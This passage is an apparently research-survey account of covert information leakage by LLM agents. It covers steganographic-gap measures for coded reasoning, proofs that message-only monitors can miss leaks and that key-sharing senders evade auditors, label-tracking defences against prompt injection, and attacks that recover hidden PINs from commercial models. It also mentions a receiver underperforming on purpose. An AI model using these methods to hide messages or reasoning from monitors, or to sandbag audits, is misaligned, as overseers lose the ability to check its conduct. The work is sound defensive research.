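Both definitions need P₀, but Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can supply it for a language model's written reasoning. To collect samples of innocent reasoning, a researcher would already have to know which samples are innocent. Samples from another model don't help much, because normal reasoning varies with the model and its training. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, which could have been a code or a harmless by-product of training.

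This objection seems weaker when someone may have tampered with an agent, because the original model then supplies P₀. It is strongest when the agent may have learned the habit in training, since there may be no clean version of the model to compare it with.

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a message enables its readers to do. A hidden message should help a reader who can decode it more than an equally capable reader who can't. They call these readers the receiver and the sentinel. An auditor sets both of them a task with a known right answer Y and some context X, and scores them with and without the message Z. If U is the best average score a reader can achieve, the usable information in Z for the receiver is

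I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)

and I_sen is the same quantity for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing by I_rec gives a normalized gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec. It is 0 if both readers benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords in their reasoning. Reading its own reasoning raised one model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model that knew only some of the codewords gained 37 points from the same text, a gap of 15 points, or 0.29 when normalized (15/52). For a model that knew none of the codewords, the normalized gap was 0.92. When a model was compared with itself, the gap was about zero.

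The measure also changed as expected in other tests. When Anwar and colleagues put a growing share of the words in a reasoning trace into cipher for the sentinel only, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher, the gap grew with the amount of training. Giving a sentinel more time to think reduced the gap, because it sometimes worked out the cipher.

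A message can leak information it doesn't state without being steganographic. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the biased loan decisions from these summaries with 88% accuracy. There was no positive gap between them, so the summaries were not steganographic by this definition. The tone still revealed the likely decision to any capable reader, so a gap of zero doesn't rule out indirect leakage.

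A positive gap can also be misleading, because the sentinel may just be bad at interpreting the text. In a later loan experiment with six planted codes, the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 points. Part of the largest gap arose because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries. When Anwar and colleagues told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. They suggest trying several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists against strong ones is better evidence of a code.

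The gap also depends on the task. In another experiment, the cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the mathematics problem, but large when it was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, some message has no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. The gap can also stay at zero if the hidden content is useful only when combined with a fact missing from the test. A receiver could also hide a gap by deliberately performing badly, although ignoring the message altogether might look suspicious.

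When the task is only to detect hidden messages, the normalized gap equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. Garby and colleagues used the same distance for agents that may not finish. For the assistant that signals with short and long replies, TV is 1/6 and the gap is 0.83. The new definition therefore includes Cachin's perfect security as the case where the gap is 1. This assumes that the receiver can always tell whether a message hides something.

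To run the test, the auditor has to replay messages to the suspected receiver and know the right answer each time. That is feasible in a laboratory when the receiver is a model reading its own reasoning, but much harder when the receiver is an outsider, such as the colleague who writes to the woman with epilepsy.

### What a monitor can conclude from messages alone

Companies usually monitor an agent by reading what it sends. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such a monitor can establish. The paper gives the monitor information about how common each secret is, how an honest sender behaves, and the exact distribution of messages, as if from unlimited observation. This information may also include which attacks to expect. But the monitor has no trustworthy record of which secret lay behind which message, since that record would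 disclose the secrets.

Take the assistant that sends short replies two-thirds of the time, and suppose that half its users have some medical condition. Write 1 for a user with the condition and 0 for a user without it. Here are three assistants that look the same to the monitor:

| Assistant | Short replies when the secret is 0 | Short replies when the secret is 1 | Short replies overall | Leakage |
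|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the secret | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 bits |
| Depends on it somewhat | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.093 bits |
| Depends on it as much as possible | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.459 bits |

More data can't help the monitor distinguish them, because it already has the exact proportions. It can only establish that the leakage is between 0 and 0.459 bits.

To leak the full bit, the assistant would have to use one length for each value of the secret, and then half its replies would be short. The warden in the earlier example could detect that. To keep the honest proportions, the third assistant always sends a short reply when the secret is 0 and sometimes does so when it is 1. A long reply then proves that the secret is 1, while a short one makes 0 three times as likely as 1. The uncertainty left after a short reply is 0.811 bits, and two-thirds of replies are short, so the leakage is

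1 − (2/3) × 0.811 ≈ 0.459 bits

An observer who knows the pattern can guess the secret correctly five times in six, up from one in two beforehand. By Smith's min-entropy measure, this is a leak of 0.74 bits.

In general, the leakage can be anything from 0 to

G = H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z)

Here S is the secret, Z is the message, and H(S,Z) is their joint entropy. The minimum is over all couplings, which are joint distributions that preserve the separate distributions of S and Z. Every coupling describes a possible sender, and mixing the one that leaks nothing with the one that leaks most gives every amount of leakage in between. G is zero only if the secret or the message has just one possible value.

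The same mathematics appears in steganography. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Schroeder de Witt and others that perfectly secure steganographic procedures correspond to couplings, and the most efficient ones to couplings with minimum entropy. How much a hidden sender can achieve is closely related to how much a monitor can't rule out.

The uncertainty can grow faster than the number of messages. With two independent secrets and two replies, a sender that knows both secrets before writing anything can leak at most 1.394 bits, more than twice 0.459. If it learns the secrets one at a time, the maximum is 1.099 bits.

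A monitor can miss a leak even if it also checks that the agent does its job properly. Pandey and colleagues give an example in which an agent reads a report of a technical fault and sends it to one of 16 repair teams. Each message contains the correct team and one extra bit, which is random in one version and equals a private bit from the report in the other. Both versions route every report correctly, and their messages have the same distribution for every team. However, the messages carry 4 bits of information about the report in the random version and 5 in the other.

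Checking an agent's work and messages together establishes how much private information leaks only if, for each correct answer, either no private information remains to leak or the agent has no choice about which authorized message to send. Ordinary email rarely meets this condition.

The interval covers every possible sender, including an honest assistant and many senders unlike any real assistant. The result therefore shows that a clean record of messages is not evidence against leaks, though it doesn't show that agents leak. Someone with independent reasons to trust the software, such as control over the machine it runs on, can reasonably conclude more.

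### The experiment with 8,192 messages

Pandey and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and 64 invented fault reports. For each report, the model had to write a one-sentence summary and name the fault's type and severity, which together gave one of 16 routes. The reports also contained administrative details that the model was told not to reveal. The private bit came from these details, and within each route it was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

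They then altered the software around the model so that the messages it sent depended on the private bit. The model itself was unaltered and still wrote every message. A reader who knew the rule linking messages to the bit recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds. Applying the same rule to the honest sender's messages recovered the bit 49.90% of the time, no better than guessing. The altered sender routed 98.60% of reports correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

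Pandey and colleagues scored each monitor by the probability that it would rate a random altered message as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. They also tried a second sender designed to keep the distribution of messages the same, and the reader recovered the bit in 97.72% of rounds.

| What the monitor uses | Messages per judgment | Score against the first sender | Score against the second sender |
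|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How unlikely the text is | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The first sender's rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The first sender's rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The rule and the true private bits | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

General-purpose monitors did not work against either sender. A monitor that knew the first sender's rule did well when it could combine 16 messages, but at its preset alarm threshold it caught only 36 of 64 altered batches, with one false alarm in 64. Pandey and colleagues did not retune that monitor for the second sender, so its score of 0.540 doesn't by itself rule out a better one. The stronger evidence is their proof that an exact version of the second sender would defeat any monitor that sees only one round's messages and the correct route.

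Despite its instructions, the honest model stated at least one of the administrative details in 18.8% of its messages. This helped the monitor. Pandey and colleagues proved that, in balanced cases like this one, the first sender changes the distribution of messages in proportion to how much honest messages depend on the private bit. An honest model that leaked less would therefore make the altered sender harder to detect. This creates a tradeoff for defenders, who have good reasons to train models not to leak.

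The experiment used one small model and one artificial task. The attacker controlled the software that runs the model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do this by itself. The private bit also changed from round to round. A lasting secret such as a diagnosis would make these two senders repeat themselves, and a monitor that knew the rule would detect this within a few rounds. However, Pandey and colleagues show that even a lasting secret can sometimes leak without changing the distribution of messages.

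### Monitors that know the secret

The negative result depends on the auditor having no record of which secret went with which message. In the example with 16 repair teams, an auditor who also receives the true private bit can tell the two agents apart with 75% accuracy from a single message, and repeated observations quickly bring the accuracy close to certainty. An auditor who knows the exact joint distribution of secrets and messages can calculate a single value for the leakage instead of a range. The last row of the table above shows this in practice.

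Developers can often get this information by testing an agent on secrets they planted. Holtzman and West, for example, gave models a secret word and compared the stories. Checking noninterference requires the same kind of paired records. Measuring the steganographic gap requires the right answer for each message, which is why it can detect codes missed by monitors that see only the messages. But a planted secret gives reliable evidence about a deployed agent only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use.

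Even with paired records, an auditor can miss a leak if the sender and receiver share a key. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in the balanced case, a sender who uses a fresh random key bit for each message can leave the joint distribution of secrets and messages unchanged. An auditor who knows every secret but not the key then finds no leakage, while the receiver can learn the private bit almost every time. The planted-secret test therefore provides good evidence about accidental leaks and senders without a key, but much weaker evidence about collusion.

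### Restricting messages with a canonical task interface

A defender can also limit the sender's freedom in composing messages. Pandey and colleagues placed a trusted program, which they call a canonical task interface, between the sender and the receiver. It extracted the fault type and severity from each message and passed on one fixed text for the corresponding route, or REJECT if it found no valid route. This resembles Lampson's idea of a restricted format for bills, and it makes the monitor active because the receiver never sees the original message.

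The receiver already used only the route, so its decisions did not change in any of 57,344 comparisons. The interface reduced the reader's accuracy in recovering the private bit from 100% to 49.95%.

A different way of reading the messages might have done better, so the proved limit matters more than this measurement. Simply counting the 17 possible texts allows up to log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits per message, which is far more than the single private bit. The useful limit comes from the fact that a correctly routed message depends only on the route. To anyone who already knows the right route, it reveals nothing more. Only routing errors can carry extra information. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each route, and ε is the fraction of reports that the sender routes wrongly, then

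leakage about the private bit, given the route ≤ 2ε

In the test, the altered sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 reports, or 1.40%, so the limit is about 0.028 bits per message. This limit applies to any sender behind the interface, including one that shares a key with the receiver. To leak 0.2 bits per message, a sender would have to misroute at least 10% of reports, which a company would probably notice.

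These limits apply to each message, so they add up if the secret stays the same. At 0.028 bits per message, 36 messages could in principle leak a full bit. The proof covers only message content, so the interface would need to control timing separately.

The harder problem is that many tasks need free text. The interface works for choosing among 16 repair teams, but nobody can reduce a negotiation or a medical explanation to 17 fixed texts. Even where a short form would do, the permitted answer may depend on the secret. The woman's assistant could fill in a form offering only "train" or "car". If it picks the train because of her epilepsy, the form passes that choice to the colleague as intended, and the limit of 2ε does not cover what the choice reveals.

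## Agent systems that track labels, and the leaks they permit

Seventeen fixed texts are too few for most agents. A more flexible defence lets the agent write freely but labels its information by source, and blocks any tool call that would send secret information to anyone not allowed to read it. Several research groups have built such systems since 2025, using versions of Denning's labels. The systems differ mostly in what they do when a secret affects a decision without appearing in any message, because blocking all these decisions also blocks much of an agent's useful work.

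### Label explosion

Costa and colleagues start from a basic agent that labels everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. This is safe but quickly becomes restrictive.

A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read something. Data derived from two sources is labeled with the intersection of their sets. Suppose the assistant of the woman with epilepsy reads a calendar entry open to her, her colleague and her manager, and then a medical file open only to her and her doctor. Only she is in both sets. From then on, the assistant can't write to the colleague, even to confirm the time of a meeting. It can't write to the doctor about the medical file either, because its context contains a calendar entry that the doctor isn't allowed to read.

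This is label explosion, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) call "label creep" in *Ghost in the Agent*. It affects trust labels too. After the assistant reads one email from a stranger, everything it produces counts as untrusted, so a rule that only trusted information may trigger a payment will block all payments.

Label checks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. Costa and colleagues' basic agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without label checks and 20.0% with them.

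Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others for reducing the problem. It estimates which messages influenced a reply, generates the reply again from those messages alone, and gives the reply only their labels. This helps when the secret is irrelevant to the reply, but the choice of which messages to leave out may depend on what they contain.

### How FIDES keeps data out of the context

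FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own system, tries to prevent label explosion by keeping sensitive text away from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES handles this as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails. Code wrapped around the email tool labels each field separately, so the date of an email can be trusted even if its text is not.
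2. FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If showing the field to the model would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context keeps its old label.
3. The main model now has to find out whether the hidden emails contain a meeting request. It sends that question to a second, quarantined model, which can read the emails but has no tools, and which may only return true or false.
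4. FIDES labels the answer with its source and also with its type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false at the bottom, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can let the main model see an untrusted true-or-false answer while untrusted free text stays hidden.
5. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the time and the participants into another variable. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable's name. FIDES checks the labels of the call and its arguments, fills in the details, and runs the call only if the policy allows it.

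Under the strictest policy, a tool call that has real consequences must depend only on trusted information, and everyone who receives one of its arguments must be allowed to read that argument. A more lenient policy might let a message contain untrusted text as long as a trusted source specifies the recipient.

Ordering types by capacity restricts how much one answer can reveal, but the labels don't record the total revealed over several answers. The join of two true-or-false labels is another true-or-false label, so the label is the same after one question as after fourteen, which are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also examine the full history of actions, so a designer could add a running count of answers.

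On AgentDojo, outsiders planted instructions in the data the agent read. With no policy in force, 152 of these prompt injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the same policies in force for both agents, none succeeded. FIDES completed 50% of the tasks under these policies, averaged over the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic agent. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, its lead grew to 16 percentage points.

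On travel tasks, the exception, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41%, compared with 73% for the basic agent. Most of these tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding that text in variables gained nothing, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68%.

In these tests, Costa and colleagues did not use the restricted output types, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. They also hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Both omissions matter for secrets, so although the results are good evidence that FIDES stops prompt injections, they provide little evidence of how well its hidden variables protect a secret.

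### What FIDES lets an observer see

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from being copied but, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, lets it influence what the agent does. Someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may therefore learn about the data behind the agent's decisions. The paper's model excludes the timing of calls and the length of network packets.

In the meeting example, anyone who can see the calendar learns whether the emails contained a meeting request. This is harmless because the user wanted the meeting to appear there. But suppose the quarantined model reported whether the medical file mentioned epilepsy, and the main model used the answer to choose between a train and a hire car. That choice would reveal the diagnosis in the same way.

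Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would be correct whatever the data contains. An agent can do such a task with the data hidden in variables. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to read the data before it can choose what to do. By their count, about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, with the share ranging from 5% in the office setting to 44% in banking.

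If the data behind such a task are secret and an outsider can see the agent's actions, no label system can fully prevent the leak, because the correct action depends on those data. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would in practice forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, but left the amounts and dates visible to the model. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no rule, but anyone who noticed it could guess that something unusual had happened in the account.

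### The leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues object that deliberate gaps of this kind are hard to audit. When a FIDES policy lets a true-or-false value through, a reviewer looking at that run can't tell whether it was the harmless release the designer intended or part of a leak. Using CaMeL as their example, they also argue that information-flow control is easy to get wrong even when designers intend no gap.

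By their account, CaMeL also uses two models. A privileged model writes a program for the user's request without reading any untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but can only return values. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels, including the label of the current branch, so it blocks a program that would email an outsider if the user's bank balance is above some threshold.

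But if the program uses an intermediate variable, the interpreter makes the mistake in Fenton's example. When the balance is high, the program skips the branch that writes to the variable, so the variable stays public and a later step can use it to decide whether to send the email.

The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels starts another attempt. Whether the security policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. Most definitions of security tolerate one such bit, but every attempt starts with clean labels, so an attacker can obtain a different bit each time. A 128-bit key is safe in practice from termination leaks within a single attempt, but an attacker can extract it in 128 attempts.

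CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, though without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues constructed both leaks as examples and report no real attack that used them.

### LLMbda and its proof

Garby and colleagues' own language, LLMbda, labels every value as well as the conversation with the model, so it has no untracked part of this kind. If a program tries to add to a public conversation from a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops the run. This closes the leak through the skipped branch, but whether the run stops can still depend on the secret.

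Retries need more care, because an error caused by secret data would make every later attempt secret too. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, tests and revises its program on artificial data until the program works, and only then runs it on the real data. The errors it learns from therefore reveal nothing about the user.

In their main theorem, Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program, including any that a model writes and executes during the run, satisfies their version of probabilistic noninterference. Under this version, a secret can change the distribution of results only through runs that don't finish. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

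The proof compares each program with an imaginary one that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret and uses a blank value instead. Since the imaginary program never uses the secret, its distribution of visible results is the same whatever the secret is. It also reaches each visible result at least as often as the real program does. So for any two secrets, a single common distribution bounds how often the real program reaches each visible result, as the definition requires.

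A further theorem extends the guarantee from the mathematical design to the running interpreter that calls the model, provided that the model's responses follow the assumed probabilities. Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are inside the program, which is not true of a real email server, and someone still has to label those sources correctly. The theorem describes only the final results of a run, so it places no limit on leaks through timing.

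LLMbda has a deliberate exception, an instruction called `endorse` that marks untrusted data as trusted. For example, an agent may let a stranger's email determine which of eight standard subject lines a reply uses, which gives the stranger at most 3 bits of influence. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. Reviewers can also find the uses of `endorse` in the program text.

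Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, pairing each with nine attacks. With three models and three repetitions, this gave 1,296 attacked runs, and Randori resisted all but two. Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had replaced. Randori blocked this attack when endorsement was disabled.

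Most of these runs were easy to resist because, in 97 of the 144 pairings, the agent's program would never call the tools that the attack needed. Those attacks would generally fail even without labels. The other 47 pairings are a better test, and Randori resisted 421 of 423 runs there. The attacks tested only whether an outsider could steer the agent, so the claim that its actions don't reveal secrets depends on the theorem.

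### Looking for influence after the run

NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, examines an agent's logs after the agent finishes. For each sensitive tool call, it first checks whether the arguments contain text from an untrusted source, even if reworded. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. If not, the source influenced the decision.

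In one example, a poisoned search result led an agent to send its research to an outside website instead of running code as it normally would have. Searching for copied instructions is of little use in such a case, because the attacker's text changed which tool the agent chose.

Cai and colleagues describe this step as querying the agent again, but in the prompt they print, they ask a model to predict what the agent would have done. A full replay would be more convincing, especially if repeated, since an agent can behave differently from one run to the next.

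Their benchmark, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, an untrusted source is supposed to affect a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. In 40 scenarios, the source changed a decision but left no clear trace in the text. NeuroTaint detected 37 of these, and FIDES detected 17.

This comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, although they fixed the labels before comparing the systems. They also used FIDES to raise an alarm whenever a path connects a source to a sensitive tool, whereas Costa and colleagues designed it to block calls. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the systems were connected. The two systems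 performed almost identically on two benchmarks by other researchers, which label unsafe actions rather than flows.

Developers could use the same method to test for leaks of secrets by replacing the woman's medical file with a neutral one and checking whether the assistant still books the train. But NeuroTaint only examines calls that took place. If the assistant never opens the car-hire page, there is no call to examine, so NeuroTaint misses the same kind of event that Fenton's monitor missed. NeuroTaint also removes sources one at a time. If the medical file and an old email both mention epilepsy, removing either one may change nothing, and the audit could clear both. The audit also can't take back a message that the agent has already sent.

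### Checking the whole plan in advance

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) moves the check to before the first tool call. The main model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. The language doesn't allow arbitrary code, so a checker can follow every route through the plan. If a condition depends on a secret, the steps in both branches inherit the secret label, even though only one branch will run. Values created inside a branch also can't be used outside it. Together these rules close the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter.

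SPA also has no retry loop, so if a plan fails the check, the request ends. SPA checks the plan before fetching any data for the request, so the rejection can't reveal those data. But SPA also stops if a tool returns something unexpected during execution, and an observer may be able to infer why.

Turning on the flow checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the success rate of attacks from 0.4% to zero. That is a large loss of completed tasks for stopping four attacks out of 949. The low attack rate without the checks suggests that fixing the plan in advance had already defeated nearly every attack in this benchmark. The flow checks may be more useful against leaks that the benchmark doesn't test.

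### Checking each call at the last moment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, argue that some leaks can't be judged until just before a tool runs. They consider an add-on for sending mail whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. Two versions share this code, but one comes with instructions to use a fixed template and the other with instructions to include a password. Li and colleagues prove that if an advance review can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, a sound reviewer can't exempt either from checks at run time.

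PACE therefore checks each call against what the user's request authorised and looks for protected text in the arguments. It recognises several standard encodings, but not paraphrases, translations or secrets split into pieces. Li and colleagues use noninterference as a standard for comparison and don't claim that PACE achieves it. They say that an observer can learn from refusals, and they don't prove a limit on how much. If PACE blocked the assistant's reply only when the draft mentioned epilepsy, a colleague who asked about one illness after another could learn the diagnosis from the missing answer.

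PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced the agents' usefulness by at most three percentage points. However, Li and colleagues tested a looser configuration than the one covered by their strongest guarantee, since it can restore a call that one of the two checks has blocked. The results therefore don't show that agents stay as useful under the version with the strongest guarantee. In a smaller test of PACE's components, even the looser version cut the completion rate on one benchmark from 66.7% to 33.3%.

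### Disclosure by omission

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, measured a leak in which the agent writes nothing secret. In one scenario, an agent knows a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants to find it out. She asks the agent to correct a shared page that contains both true and false statements about him. The agent deletes the false ones, which reveals that the remaining statements are true.

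When the agent's only defence was detailed written instructions about consent, 75.6% of the secret items leaked in this way. With Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, 2.3% did. In FlowSeal, code that the agent can't bypass intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient isn't authorised, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. This model doesn't see the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to influence its decision.

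FIDES also checks its policies in ordinary code, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to contrast it with FlowSeal by saying that the model performs all the enforcement in FIDES. The relevant difference is that FIDES checks only labels, while FlowSeal's checker also checks what an action would reveal.

FlowSeal's guarantee holds only if the checker is right, and most of its usefulness depends on the checker too. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every unauthorised recipient, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, 24.9% of the secret items leaked in a related attack. With the real checker, 0.5% leaked in that attack and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks.

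The checker also held back proper disclosures. In tests where the data's owner would consent if asked, FlowSeal released only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences, partly because the agent asked for consent less often.

### Strict and relaxed rules

Most of these papers report how much work an agent completes under looser and stricter rules:

| Agent and model | AgentDojo tasks | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
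|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | Average of four settings | 84% (no checks) | 42% (label checks) |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Average of four settings | 61% (no checks) | 50% (label checks) |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% (no checks) | 38% (label checks) |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | Banking | 75% (endorsement allowed) | 63% (no endorsement) |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | All four settings | 53% (no flow checks) | 29% (flow checks) |

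The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, and the banking figures have margins of error of around 20 points. Still, strict rules reduced useful work in every case, often by almost half. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's designers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

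These numbers mostly reflect rules about trust, which stop a stranger's text from triggering an important action, rather than rules about secrecy. The FIDES experiments hid only untrusted data, and SPA rejected plans mainly because they passed untrusted results to sensitive tools. FlowSeal's always-block test comes closer to measuring strict secrecy, and the agent completed nothing in it. But that test was unusually harsh, since every recipient was unknown and the data's owners ignored all requests for consent.

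Garby and colleagues seem right that exceptions should be explicit. CaMeL leaked where its label tracking stopped without anyone having decided that it should. If designers have to write down each exception, reviewers can at least examine it. Costa and colleagues also seem right that agents need exceptions, because a data-dependent task can't be done without acting on the data. For the other four-fifths of AgentDojo's tasks, strict rules look much more practical, provided that the model can work well enough with data it can't see.

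Explicit exceptions don't determine how much a permitted release reveals. LLMbda's `endorse` changes only trust labels. Garby and colleagues explain that the same construction could instead release secrets, but the theorem would then protect only the trust labels. Someone would still have to add up how much each release reveals, perhaps with a fixed limit for each recipient. For example, a policy that lets the assistant choose between a train and a hire car releases at most one bit per trip, but after a year of trips the colleague would probably notice that the woman never drives.

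## Experiments on secrets that influence unrelated outputs

Once an agent has read a secret, the safest label tracker marks everything the agent writes afterwards as secret too. Two studies from November 2026 found that this caution is at least partly justified even when the agent's next task is unrelated to the secret, such as making up a list of random numbers. Experimenters put a number in a model's context and told the model to keep it private. The model's answers to unrelated requests contained enough traces of the number for an attacker to work it out, often exactly.

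### Why a secret affects every later word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If c is the context and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens written so far, the model draws token t from

P(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Everything in c enters this calculation, including a PIN unrelated to the task. Training may make the PIN's effect very small, but probabilistic noninterference requires it to be exactly zero, and nothing in the design ensures that. The model can therefore leak information unintentionally.

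Suppose a model asked for random digits writes 7 in 10% of cases with one PIN in its context and in 12% with another. If the two PINs are equally likely, each digit reveals less than a thousandth of a bit about which PIN is in the context. But an observer who only counted sevens could pick the right PIN 95% of the time after about 2,600 digits. An observer who also knew how the PIN changes the frequencies of the other digits would need fewer.

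Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, trained a simple classifier to read a four-digit PIN from the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it began an unrelated list of numbers. For PINs not used in training, the classifier got the first digit right 97.8% of the time and averaged about 80% accuracy over the four positions. The PIN is thus still present in the model's activations while it chooses the numbers, although this doesn't show how much of the PIN reaches the output.

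To leak anything, the model also needs some choice in what it writes. When the same researchers asked for numbers between 1 and 10, Qwen3-8B produced nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and an attacker did no better than chance. Lack of choice is probably also why the stock jokes in Holtzman and West's experiment leaked nothing.

### The predicate inference game

Fairoze and colleagues describe the attack as a game. A challenger draws a model and a context c at random and keeps the context hidden. A predicate φ is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether a medical file mentions epilepsy. The attacker, who sees only the text that any customer would see, sends k prompts, reads the k replies and guesses whether φ(c) is 1 or 0.

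Before the game, the attacker practises on the public version of the model. They write their own contexts, with secrets they already know, and use the replies to estimate P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to prompt p when the answer to the question is b. During the game, they calculate

L_b = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

for b = 0 and b = 1, and choose whichever is larger. This is the best possible strategy if the estimates are right. Since nobody can list every possible reply, Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models, which they call decoders, to make the estimates. For numeric secrets, they treated each digit as a question with ten possible answers.

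The colleague of the woman with epilepsy could practise entirely on his own subscription. Only the model's provider would see those queries, and the same decoder would work on anyone who uses that model. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of practising on Claude Opus 4.6 at up to $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for their strongest attack on four-digit ones.

### Digits recovered from eight commercial models

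The experiment used eight commercial models available in April 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each received a random number with instructions not to reveal, hint at or encode it, followed by a request for something harmless, such as a table of made-up data, a recipe or a list of random numbers.

The decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But there are only 100 possible two-digit secrets, and each one in the test had also appeared in training, so a decoder could learn to recognize each number separately. The four-digit results are stronger evidence because the decoders had seen few or none of the test numbers before. The decoders recovered 82% of these secrets in full from Opus and 44% from Gemini, where guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries.

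The 82% came from an attack in which each prompt depended on the digits already guessed. With fixed prompts, the figure for Opus was 44%. Adapting the prompts in this way reduced the attack's success on Gemini from 44% to 23%. With eight-digit secrets, the best attack on Gemini got 41% of the digits right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Each figure is the best that Fairoze and colleagues found for that model across many prompts and several decoders, so the figures probably overstate the attack's success a little. The signal is real, though, because decoders trained on shuffled secrets did at most two percentage points better than chance.

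GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted much better. Fairoze and colleagues write that neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. But they also report that for seven of the eight models, all except GPT-5.4 nano, the best attack got the first of eight digits right more than 30% of the time, so Grok 4.1 Fast's resistance seems incomplete.

Leakage was greatest when the task was to generate many numbers of the same length as the secret. Open-ended writing and conversation revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets.

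### Length, style and stored memories

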